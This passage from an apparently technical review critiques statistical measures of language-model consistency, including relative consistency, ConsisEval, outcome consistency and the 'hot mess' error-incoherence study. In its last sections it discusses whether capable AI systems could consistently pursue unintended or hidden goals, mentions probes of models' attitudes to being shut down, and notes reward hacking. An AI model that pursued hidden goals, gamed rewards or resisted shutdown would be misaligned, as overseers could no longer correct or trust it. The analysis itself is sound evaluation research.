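| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0% | 8.0% | 95.2% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
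| ROPES, ordinary training | 844 | 65.7% | 52.1% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| ROPES, unlikelihood | 844 | 68.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| ROPES, contrastive estimation | 844 | 76.6% | 64.7% | 100% | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| CondaQA, changed scope | 196 | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| CondaQA, paraphrase | 196 | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100% | 0.63 | 0.76 |

PERSPECTRUM tests whether a model can tell if a statement supports or opposes a claim, and MC-TACO tests common sense about time. The two CondaQA rows are for the smaller model with ordinary training. The effect sizes and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

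PERSPECTRUM and the ROPES model of Gardner and colleagues have almost the same relative consistency, even though the effect size is twice as large on PERSPECTRUM. This is because ROPES has more than four times as many bundles, and a larger test makes it easier to distinguish a small excess from chance. Under random scattering, the standard deviation of bundle consistency with *n* bundles is about *a*(1 − *a*)/√*n*. The number of standard deviations between the result and chance is therefore about √*n* times the effect size, and the normal distribution converts this number into a percentile.

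| Bundles | Effect size 0.05 | Effect size 0.10 | Effect size 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 400 | 84% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 1,600 | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

These approximate values ignore ties, which add several points on a test of 100 bundles. On a large enough test, even a slight positive effect brings a model's relative consistency close to 100%, and a slight negative effect brings it close to 0%. The measure works like a one-sided significance test, so the difference between 95% and 99% doesn't measure how much two models differ in consistency.

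Relative consistency can't separate models that all score 100%. Johnson and Marasović describe the model with ordinary training on ROPES as already at the ceiling, but its bundle consistency was 52.1%, and a model with the same accuracy could reach 65.7%. Very few random arrangements would beat 52.1%, but a trained model's answers aren't randomly arranged. Contrastive estimation produced the highest bundle consistency of the three models but the lowest effect size, at 0.34 against 0.40 and 0.41. The drop may be sampling error, since each effect size has a standard error of about 0.03. Relative consistency doesn't reflect the drop, though, so three scores of 100% aren't enough to show that the tendency to answer consistently did not weaken.

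Relative consistency and this effect size both use a single accuracy for originals and edits, but Gardner and colleagues report separate accuracies, which often differ. On MC-TACO, the model was 38.0% accurate on the originals and 14.0% on the edits. If its answers to the two were independent, it would get both right in 5.3% of bundles, not the 6.8% that the average accuracy implies. Kappa calculated from the separate accuracies is 0.13, about twice the effect size in the table. Averaging unequal accuracies always overstates the consistency expected by chance, so it ranks the model too low.

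The reanalysis also assumes that accuracy on the sampled originals matches accuracy on the full original test. This assumption fails for IMDb, a set of film reviews that the reanalysis leaves out. The model scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews. If it had also scored 93.8% on the sampled originals, at least 78.0% of bundles would have to be fully correct, but Gardner and colleagues report 77.8%. Even this small shortfall means that accuracy on the sampled originals must have differed from accuracy on the full test.

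Johnson and Marasović concede that their formula wrongly treats all questions as equally difficult. It also ignores any built-in tendencies of the model or the test. As with kappa, differences in difficulty alone can raise the score. Johnson and Marasović interpret the 95.2% on MC-TACO as a sign that the model generalised well in the few cases it got right, but a handful of easy bundles could produce the same score.

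They also advise against bundles of more than two questions in most cases, because one closely related pair can raise the score for the whole bundle. In their own CondaQA results, for example, the smaller model with ordinary training had a relative consistency of 99.9% when all four versions of a passage were in one bundle. Its pairwise scores were 100% for paraphrases, but only 17.1% for changes of scope and 10.1% for removed negations. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, a later study of CondaQA (2025), uses accuracy and the share of fully correct groups.

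### Scaling between the lowest and highest possible score

A simpler adjustment is range scaling, which places bundle consistency between the lowest and highest values that accuracy allows:

range-scaled consistency = (*c* − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In the illustration, the model with 130 correct answers can have 30 to 65 full bundles. It has 45, so it scores 15/35, or 0.43. The model with 150 correct answers can have 50 to 75 and has 55, so it scores 5/25, or 0.20. These scores don't automatically approach 0 or 1 as the test grows, but Johnson and Marasović prefer relative consistency because range scaling doesn't show whether a model is above or below chance.

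The score expected by chance also changes with accuracy. If the answers are unrelated, the range-scaled score is approximately 1 − *a* when accuracy *a* is above 50%, and *a* when it is below. In the study by Gardner and colleagues, chance is therefore about 0.12 on PERSPECTRUM, where the model scored 0.23, and about 0.40 on ROPES, where the model scored 0.44. Range scaling gives the ROPES model a much higher score, although that score is much closer to chance.

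Range scaling is a form of conditional consistency. Above 50% accuracy, the scaled score is the share of wrong answers whose partner in the bundle is also wrong. The model with 130 correct answers has 70 wrong ones, and 30 of these are in bundles where both answers are wrong, which again gives 0.43. Below 50%, the score is the share of right answers whose partner is also right. Because the score's meaning changes at 50%, comparisons between a model above that line and one below it are hard to interpret.

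Johnson and Marasović mention another alternative, the share of full bundles among those with at least one correct answer. The share is 45 out of 85 (0.53) for the less accurate model and 55 out of 95 (0.58) for the more accurate one, so this measure ranks the more accurate model higher, while the other adjustments rank it lower.

### Solving the easy question after the hard one

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?*, developed another score with a similar name. Their benchmark, ConsisEval, pairs each easy question with a harder one that requires all the same steps and more. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms two houses have if each house has three, and the harder one asks how many windows those bedrooms have if each bedroom has two. The benchmark has 298 pairs in mathematics, 164 in programming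 and 270 in following instructions. GPT-4 drafted the hard questions, and human annotators selected and corrected them.

The consistency score is the probability that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one. Because a model's answers vary between runs, Yang and colleagues estimate its probability of success on each question, *p*(easy) and *p*(hard), and sum over all pairs:

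consistency score = Σ *p*(easy) × *p*(hard) / Σ *p*(hard)

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score over the three subjects, at 92.2%, and other leading models of early 2024 scored nearly as high. More capable models usually scored higher. On programming, Kendall's tau between accuracy on the hard questions and the consistency score was 0.80.

To allow for this, Yang and colleagues calculate a relative consistency score, which is a form of range scaling:

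relative score = (consistency score − lower bound) / (upper bound − lower bound)

They first derived strict bounds by keeping all the probabilities but changing which easy question goes with which hard one. These bounds were sometimes close to 0 and 1, so the researchers replaced them with assumptions. The lower bound is the average accuracy on easy questions, which is the consistency score expected if success on the two questions in a pair were unrelated. For the upper bound they assume that every easy question raises the probability of success by the same amount, *μ*, over its harder partner:

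upper bound = Σ (*p*(hard) + *μ*) × *p*(hard) / Σ *p*(hard)

| Model and subject | Lower bound | Consistency score | Upper bound | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, programming | 85.5% | 88.1% | 93.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, programming | 34.5% | 74.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 96.2% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 54.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, mathematics | 96.5% | 96.5% | 98.1% | 0.6% |

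Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo could become much more consistent at programming without becoming more capable, while Llama 2 70B is already notably consistent for its ability. Substituting the bounds into the formula reduces the relative score to the covariance of *p*(easy) and *p*(hard) divided by the variance of *p*(hard), which is the slope of a regression of *p*(easy) on *p*(hard). GPT-4 Turbo's score of 34.8% means that if its chance of solving one hard programming question is ten percentage points higher than its chance of solving another, its chance of solving the paired easy question is on average 3.5 points higher.

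A slope can be negative or greater than 1, so the two bounds are not true limits. The upper bound can exceed 100%. Suppose a model gives the same answer on every run, solves 80% of the hard questions and 90% of the easy ones, and never fails an easy question if it solves the harder partner. Its consistency score is 100%, the best possible, but the upper bound is 110%, so its relative score is 50%.

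The relative score is also fragile when accuracy is high. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.6% in mathematics because its consistency score exceeded the lower bound by about 0.01 percentage points. The relative score also depends on how many answers are sampled. Yang and colleagues drew 20 answers per question from the smaller models, but stopped after three for large and commercial models if at least one was correct. Estimates from three answers exaggerate the variation between hard questions, which raises the upper bound and lowers the relative score. In a check with Llama 3 8B, the relative score needed about 15 answers per question to stabilize, while the consistency score needed only about five. Part of the gap between large and small models may come from this difference in sampling.

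The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on 2,500 school mathematics problems, varying the share of hard ones. Both scores generally rose with that share, but a mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems made the model more consistent than hard problems alone did. These models all used the same sampling method, so comparing them is more reliable than comparing GPT-4 Turbo with smaller models.

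## Measuring variation between repeated runs

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers can estimate each task's success rate by running it several times, which a single run doesn't allow. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses these rates to score how repeatable an agent's results are. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into a steady part and a part that varies from run to run.

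### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They propose twelve measures, which cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, an agent's ability to predict its own failures, and safety. One of the twelve is outcome consistency, which records only whether each run succeeded. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p*, it is

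outcome consistency = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a result scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the variance is at most 0.25. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all five results are the same, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

Outcome consistency is raw consistency on a different scale. Two runs of a task have the same result with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², and outcome consistency is twice that probability minus 1. If two runs agree on 90% of tasks, outcome consistency is 0.80, and if they agree on half, it is 0. It is equivalent to a kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%, whatever the agent's accuracy.

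Like error consistency, outcome consistency treats all failures as the same result. Rabanser and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot that gave different, incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question. They argue that low outcome consistency would have revealed the problem before release. But if all ten answers were wrong, outcome consistency on that question would be 1.

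Their other consistency measures concern how the agent reached its result. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. Another is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into the other's, as a share of the longer sequence. Agents scored much higher on the frequency of actions than on their order, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign that agents reliably choose the same kinds of action but vary the order. However, the frequency score can by definition never be lower than the order score, because any difference in frequencies also requires edits to the sequence, while a change of order requires edits but leaves the frequencies the same. Only the size of the gap between the scores is therefore informative.

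Resource consistency measures how much cost and time vary between runs. If the standard deviation is half the average, the score is about 0.61.

### The formula in the preprint

In a February 2026 preprint, Rabanser and colleagues used a different formula for outcome consistency. To account for the agent's success rate *p* on each task, they divided the task's variance between runs by *p*(1 − *p*). But when each run can only succeed or fail, that variance is also *p*(1 − *p*), apart from a small correction for the number of runs, so the formula divided the variance by itself.

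With five runs, the correction multiplies the variance by 5/4. Every task with mixed results therefore scored 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times. Tasks with five identical results scored 1, so the whole score was

preprint score = 1.25 × (share of tasks with five identical results) − 0.25

An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs on every task got the same score as one that succeeded in three out of five. The score could also be negative, although the preprint gives its range as 0 to 1. The score also depended heavily on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds at every task with probability 0.95 gets identical results on about 77% of tasks over five runs, but on only about 36% over 20 runs.

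Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge a mistake in the preprint. In the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they divide every task's variance by 0.25. This formula does distinguish four successes from three but no longer adjusts for accuracy.

### How accuracy affects outcome consistency

The preprint describes all twelve measures as independent of raw accuracy. An appendix to the conference version repeats the claim for outcome consistency, on the grounds that the formula divides by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy. But the new formula always divides by 0.25, which is the largest possible variance only when accuracy is 50%.

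An agent with the same success rate on every task scores 0.04 if that rate is 60% and 0.81 if it is 95%. The runs are independent in both cases, so the difference in scores comes entirely from accuracy.

When tasks differ in difficulty, the score has two parts. With *a* for the agent's overall accuracy,

outcome consistency = (2*a* − 1)² + 4 × (variance of success rates between tasks)

The first part depends only on accuracy and sets the lowest possible score. The second part is larger when the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others.

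Researchers can remove the effect of accuracy by averaging before they divide. If *p* is the success rate on a task and *a* is the accuracy over all tasks, they average *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, divide by *a*(1 − *a*), and subtract the result from 1. This gives kappa between two runs, because the ratio is observed disagreement over expected disagreement. Two runs disagree on a task with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two unrelated sets of results with accuracy *a* would disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). The preprint's aim was sound, and it could have achieved it by dividing the averages instead of dividing separately for each task.

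In terms of kappa, outcome consistency is (2*a* − 1)² + 4*a*(1 − *a*) × kappa, which gives the values below.

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency, kappa 0 | Outcome consistency, kappa 0.5 | Outcome consistency, kappa 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
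| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The scores are the same for 5% and 95% accuracy, so a weak agent can look very consistent because it nearly always fails. Rabanser and colleagues saw signs of this on GAIA, a test of general assistance that requires web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Some models were more consistent on the harder tasks, which they say is probably because low accuracy produces consistent failure. Other models were less consistent on those tasks. The formula allows both patterns, because a drop in accuracy raises the lowest possible score for a model below 50% and lowers it for a model well above 50%.

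Faulty tasks have a similar effect. If a mistake in the answer key makes a task impossible to pass, every agent fails it every time and so gets a consistency score of 1 on it. This may be why removing faulty tasks from τ-bench in the preprint raised accuracy and made the agents' confidence look better founded, but didn't reliably raise consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy. They call the objection that a perfectly accurate model is trivially consistent "correct at the limit but practically vacuous", since agents are far from perfect on realistic tests and researchers keep designing harder ones. They add that two equally accurate agents can differ in whether they fail the same tasks in every run. This matters because developers can find the fault, or avoid giving the agent those tasks, only if the failures are consistent.

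The second point is right. In the table, an agent with 60% accuracy can have any score from 0.04 to 1. But accuracy limits the score even when it is well below 100%. At 80% accuracy, for example, the score can't fall below 0.36. A chart of outcome consistency against release date has this problem, which comparing agents of equal accuracy would avoid.

### Reliability gains over 24 months

For the conference version, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Each model attempted GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from the airline section of τ-bench, with five attempts at each task. The airline section originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were removed after other researchers found errors in them.

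Accuracy rose steadily with release date, but overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench, where agents work with a fixed set of tools in a simulated environment, and smaller on GAIA, where they use the open internet. Of the consistency measures, agents struggled most with outcome consistency.

If outcome consistency stayed flat, that would be weak evidence that agents had not become more repeatable, because the score also depends on accuracy. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% while kappa stays the same, outcome consistency doesn't change. If accuracy rises from 30% to 50%, outcome consistency falls unless kappa rises. Gains in accuracy raise the score only once accuracy is above 50%.

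However, outcome consistency makes up only one ninth of the preprint's overall reliability score, so the overall finding doesn't depend mainly on it. The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and outcome consistency is a third of the consistency score. Some of the other parts also depend on accuracy. Predictability, for example, is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's stated confidence. An agent that gives its own average accuracy as its confidence on every task can't tell its successes from its failures, but it scores 0.75 if that accuracy is 50% and about 0.95 if it is 95%.

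In the preprint, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones from the same family. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more. In the conference version, they reported that larger models were on average more reliable overall. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because overall reliability differs from consistency and the set of models had changed. But the preprint's finding was based partly on the faulty formula.

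Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. At that setting, the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change the temperature, so they ran with their default settings. The different settings could explain part of any difference in consistency between reasoning models and other models. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that their results may overstate the consistency of agents that run at higher temperatures.

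### Bias from a small number of runs

Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% has an outcome consistency of 0, but five runs can never split evenly, and sometimes all five have the same result by luck. With *K* runs, the average measured score is

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*

For five runs, the excess is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/5.

| True success rate | True score | Average score from five runs |
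|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The excess is largest for the least consistent agents, so using few runs also makes agents look more alike. Adding tasks doesn't remove the bias, because every task has the same bias. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable, because the excess is larger with three runs than with five.

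If the runs are independent, the corrected score is 1 − (1 − *s*) × *K*/(*K* − 1), where *s* is the measured score and *K* is the number of runs. A measured score of 0.232 from five runs becomes 1 − 0.768 × 1.25, or 0.04. The preprint's variance includes this correction, but the conference version's doesn't.

The random error in the score depends on the number of tasks. Suppose that all five results are the same on 13 of the 26 τ-bench tasks, and one of the five differs on each of the other 13. The score is 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.81. A difference of 0.1 between two agents on this test could easily be due to chance.

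### Steady and varying error

Hägele and colleagues ask what a highly capable AI system's failures will look like. The system might steadily pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend, or it might behave erratically and pursue no goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, proposed in a 2023 essay that more intelligent systems behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory.

To measure this, they use a standard result from statistics:

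error = bias² + variance

Here the error is the average squared distance between the model's results and the correct one. The squared bias is the squared distance between the model's average result and the correct one. The variance is the average squared distance between the model's results and their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time, and 1 if its errors average to zero.

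Statisticians usually apply this formula to models they retrain many times on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep the model fixed and ask it each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, they use ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and draw three answers with each.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tests were GPQA (difficult science questions), MMLU, SWE-bench (programming), and questions about a model's attitudes to matters such as being shut down. For open-ended answers to the shutdown questions, they measured only how much the meaning varied, because there is no correct answer.

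### The chance that a retry succeeds

When each run either passes or fails and the error is squared, a task's error-incoherence equals its success rate, *p*. The average result is *p* and the correct result is 1, so the squared bias is (1 − *p*)². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the mean squared error is the sum of the two, 1 − *p*. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this error, which is *p*.

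Over a whole test, error-incoherence is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) across tasks divided by the sum of 1 − *p*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run would succeed on a retry. The chance that the failed run came from a given task is proportional to that task's failure rate, 1 − *p*, and a new run of that task succeeds with probability *p*.

Suppose an agent always solves half of its tasks, never solves a quarter, and solves the remaining quarter 60% of the time. In 100 runs, it fails 25 times on the impossible tasks and 10 times on the uncertain ones. If it retried all 35 failed runs, 6 would succeed, so error-incoherence is 6/35, or 0.17. Error-incoherence is also 1 minus the conditional consistency of failures, which is the share of failed runs that would fail again.

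If all tasks are equally hard, error-incoherence equals accuracy.

| Success rate on every task | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

As accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09 while error-incoherence rises from 0.60 to 0.90. The more accurate agent's results vary less, but variance makes up a larger share of its error because squared bias falls much faster. An agent that fails at random once in 100 runs has an error-incoherence of 0.99.

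When tasks differ in difficulty, the relation to accuracy is

error-incoherence = accuracy × (1 − kappa)

where kappa is again the kappa between two runs. So for pass/fail results, error-incoherence can't exceed accuracy, and it rises in proportion to accuracy if kappa stays the same. In a blog summary, Hägele and colleagues say that taking a share of the total error separates the type of error from the error rate. For pass/fail results it does so only in part.

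The identity applies directly to SWE-bench, where Hägele and colleagues use squared error on individual unit tests, the small automatic checks that a program has to pass. Error-incoherence is then the chance that a failed unit test would pass in another run, with each programming task weighted equally regardless of how many tests it has.

It doesn't carry over unchanged to Hägele and colleagues' main measure for multiple-choice questions, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a logarithm-based measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This measure finds the model's average answer by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the result. If a model only names an option, the other options have a probability of zero, whose logarithm is infinite, so they replace zero with a tiny positive number.

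On a two-option question, the KL version pushes the average answer almost entirely onto whichever option the model chooses more often. If the model is right 60% of the time, the average answer is almost exactly correct, so nearly all the error counts as variance and error-incoherence is close to 1 instead of 0.60. If the model is right 40% of the time, error-incoherence is about 0.67 instead of 0.40. The KL version still rises with accuracy on each question until it reaches its maximum, but it no longer equals the chance that a retry succeeds.

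The main results for the Claude and OpenAI models come from a different format, in which the model gives a probability for each option. A model that always gave four options 25% each would have no variance, so, like other constant responders, it would have an error-incoherence of 0 without knowing any of the answers.

Using too few runs underestimates error-incoherence. With squared error and *K* independent runs, the estimated variance is on average (*K* − 1)/*K* times its true value, while the estimate of total error is unbiased. Error-incoherence is therefore about 3% too low with 30 runs and 20% too low with five. Hägele and colleagues say they know of no unbiased estimators for their multiple-choice measures, and show that the values settle at around 30 answers per question. For squared error, multiplying the variance by *K*/(*K* − 1) corrects the estimates of both bias and variance,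 but their design would need a more elaborate correction because answers that share the same worked examples aren't fully independent.

### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

Hägele and colleagues report, as their most robust finding, that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. They sorted questions by the model's average reasoning length and split them into groups of equal size. On GPQA and SWE-bench, error-incoherence was higher in groups with longer reasoning or more actions. The slopes differed, and on SWE-bench o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest and rose fastest.

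Accuracy can't explain this trend. Models did worse on the questions they reasoned about longest, and under squared error lower accuracy would by itself reduce error-incoherence. On SWE-bench, where the retry identity holds, the models failed more unit tests on the longer tasks, but a failed test was more likely to pass in another run, so kappa must have been lower on those tasks.

Harder questions could produce both longer reasoning and more variation between answers. To hold difficulty constant, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length for that question. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning.

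This still doesn't show that long reasoning causes varied errors. A model may reason for longer when it is undecided, which is also when its answer could go either way. When Hägele and colleagues made models reason for longer by raising the reasoning limit, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen. The evidence better supports long reasoning as a sign of uncertainty than as a cause of it.

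The results for the safety questions are weaker. Hägele and colleagues left out the sets of multiple-choice safety questions that showed no noticeable trend, so the remaining sets can't show how common the trend is. On the open-ended versions, where they plotted every set, the answers varied more when the reasoning was longer, with a few exceptions.

### Model size on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues gave 5,700 MMLU questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

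The squared bias shrank at a similar rate in all groups. Variance shrank quickly on easy questions but slowly on hard ones, so it made up a growing share of the error on the latter. The pattern on GPQA was similar. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence also tended to be higher in larger Gemma 3 models, but not in larger Llama 3 models.

The identity helps to interpret these opposite trends, but only roughly, because the main results use the KL version. Suppose accuracy on hard questions rises from 30% in a smaller model to 60% in a larger one, while kappa stays at 0.4. Error-incoherence then doubles from 0.18 to 0.36, even though the larger model is just as repeatable after accounting for its accuracy. Accuracy did improve fastest on the hardest questions, so some rise in error-incoherence was to be expected there.

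The fall in error-incoherence on easy questions is more informative because higher accuracy alone would raise it slightly. If accuracy rises from 90% to 97% and kappa stays at 0.5, error-incoherence rises from 0.45 to 0.49. For it to fall to 0.20, kappa would have to rise to about 0.79. So on easy questions, larger models probably become more repeatable than their accuracy alone would make them, and they repeat most of the errors they still make. Some of those errors may come from faults in the answer key, although Hägele and colleagues assume it has none.

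Grouping questions by the length of the largest model's reasoning may also exaggerate the trend on hard questions. If long reasoning is a sign of uncertainty, the hardest group contains the questions on which that model was most uncertain, and smaller models may have been uncertain on different ones. Reasoning lengths were correlated across model sizes, which limits this effect but doesn't rule it out.

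### A trained optimizer and averaged answers

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The function had four variables and was much steeper in some directions than in others. The training data were 20,000 paths produced by a real optimizer, with each position and step written as digits. The models had 47,000 to 5 million parameters and learned to predict the next step from the current position.

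Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

In this experiment, variance means variation between runs from different starting points. The models always chose their most probable output, so two runs from the same starting point would be identical. A model that always stopped a little short of the lowest point would be predictable, but it would stop on different sides depending on where it began. These shortfalls would largely cancel in the average, so they would count as variance instead of bias. The result is evidence about how errors build up over long sequences, but it doesn't measure repeatability as the other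 experiments do.

Hägele and colleagues also tested ensembling, or combining several answers to the same question. They drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As expected for squared error, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. If variance makes up half the error of single answers, it makes up only 1/33 of the error of an average of 32. So error-incoherence depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't combine attempts like this, because it can't undo actions such as sending a payment.

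### From varied errors to the absence of a goal

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. This conclusion goes well beyond what error-incoherence measures.

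In ordinary use, an agent is incoherent if its actions undermine each other or don't fit together. Error-incoherence is calculated from the final results of repeated runs, so it doesn't measure whether the actions within a run serve a common purpose. An agent could work steadily towards a different goal in each run and have a high score. It could also pursue the same harmful goal in every run but succeed only half the time, and its results would vary just as much. An agent that produces the same useless output every time has a score of 0.

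In the paper's survey, five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence in the ordinary sense, meaning how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Hägele and colleagues reverse the coherence ranking and label it error-incoherence, but the survey measures opinions about a different property, because nobody judged what share of an entity's errors varied between attempts.

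The emphasis on model size is also stronger than the evidence supports. According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings. These are the hardest multiple-choice questions, the synthetic optimizer and the survey. On the hardest questions, the trend is noisy and accuracy alone pushes the incoherence score up. In the synthetic optimizer, variance means something else. On easy questions, larger models are less incoherent. The blog summary more accurately calls the relationship inconsistent. The results better support the more cautious claim that size alone is unlikely to eliminate varied errors.

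Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, one that moves from state to state according to fixed rules, and argue that only a vanishingly small share of such systems behave like optimizers of a fixed goal. The same is true of systems that answer science questions correctly, yet training still produces those. The argument therefore shows that a model won't become a coherent optimizer by accident, but not how easily training could produce one. They also argue that small errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. The experiments give this argument more support, though the strength of the effect depends on how well future models correct themselves.

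The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Measuring bias requires a known correct result, so nearly all the tasks had right answers or unit tests. A wrong answer to a science question is weak evidence of whether a model has a goal of its own, even if the model repeats it often. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they can say little about open-ended or hidden goals. The results don't rule out a future model that makes random mistakes on exams but consistently pursues an unintended goal when it can.

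They divide bias into a model's deviation from its training objective and that objective's deviation from what the developers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tests, but expect it to dominate when a capable model has a badly chosen objective, because more capable models would be better at pursuing whatever they were trained to pursue. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. The recommendation may be sound, but it relies on their assumption about capable models, because their tests contained almost none of the second kind of bias.

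## Which baseline counts as chance

Kappa and relative consistency compare a model with one whose answers to two wordings of the same question are unrelated. Researchers define "unrelated" in different ways, and whether a model looks consistent can depend on the definition.

The accuracy baseline assumes that errors are independent and that every question is equally hard, so it depends only on the model's overall accuracy. Error consistency and relative consistency both use it. The difficulty baseline also assumes independent errors, but gives each question its own success rate. The habit baseline, which Cohen's original kappa uses, ignores correctness and assumes that the model draws its answers at random in its usual proportions, such as "yes" 90% of the time.

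### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a model takes a yes/no test and has a success rate of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. For any given question, its answers to two phrasings are independent, so only the question's difficulty links them.

- Accuracy is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70.
- Agreement in correctness is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 on easy questions and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 on hard ones, or 0.66 overall.
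- Chance agreement under the accuracy baseline is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Kappa is (0.66 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.19.

A yes-sayer model answers "yes" at random to 90% of questions. If "yes" is correct for 75% of them, the model is also 70% accurate, and its answers to two phrasings of the same question agree 82% of the time.

| Baseline | Mixed-difficulty model, agreement 0.66 | Yes-sayer, agreement 0.82 |
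|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | chance 0.58, kappa 0.19 | chance 0.58, kappa 0.57 |
| Difficulty | chance 0.66, kappa 0 | chance 0.82, kappa 0 |
| Habit | chance 0.50, kappa 0.32 | chance 0.82, kappa 0 |

The habit figures for the mixed-difficulty model assume that it says "yes" half the time. Under the accuracy baseline, the yes-sayer looks much more consistent than the other model, although its answers don't depend on the questions. The habit baseline reveals this, but it doesn't remove the effect of accuracy. A model whose answers each had an independent 70% chance of being correct would still have a kappa of 0.16 under that baseline, because its knowledge makes both answers to a question more likely to be correct.

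The habit baseline therefore tests whether a model's answers depend on the questions at all. The accuracy baseline tests whether the model tends to succeed on the same questions in both phrasings. To find out whether the model treats two phrasings as the same question, a researcher also has to account for how difficult each question is.

### Consistency or shared difficulty

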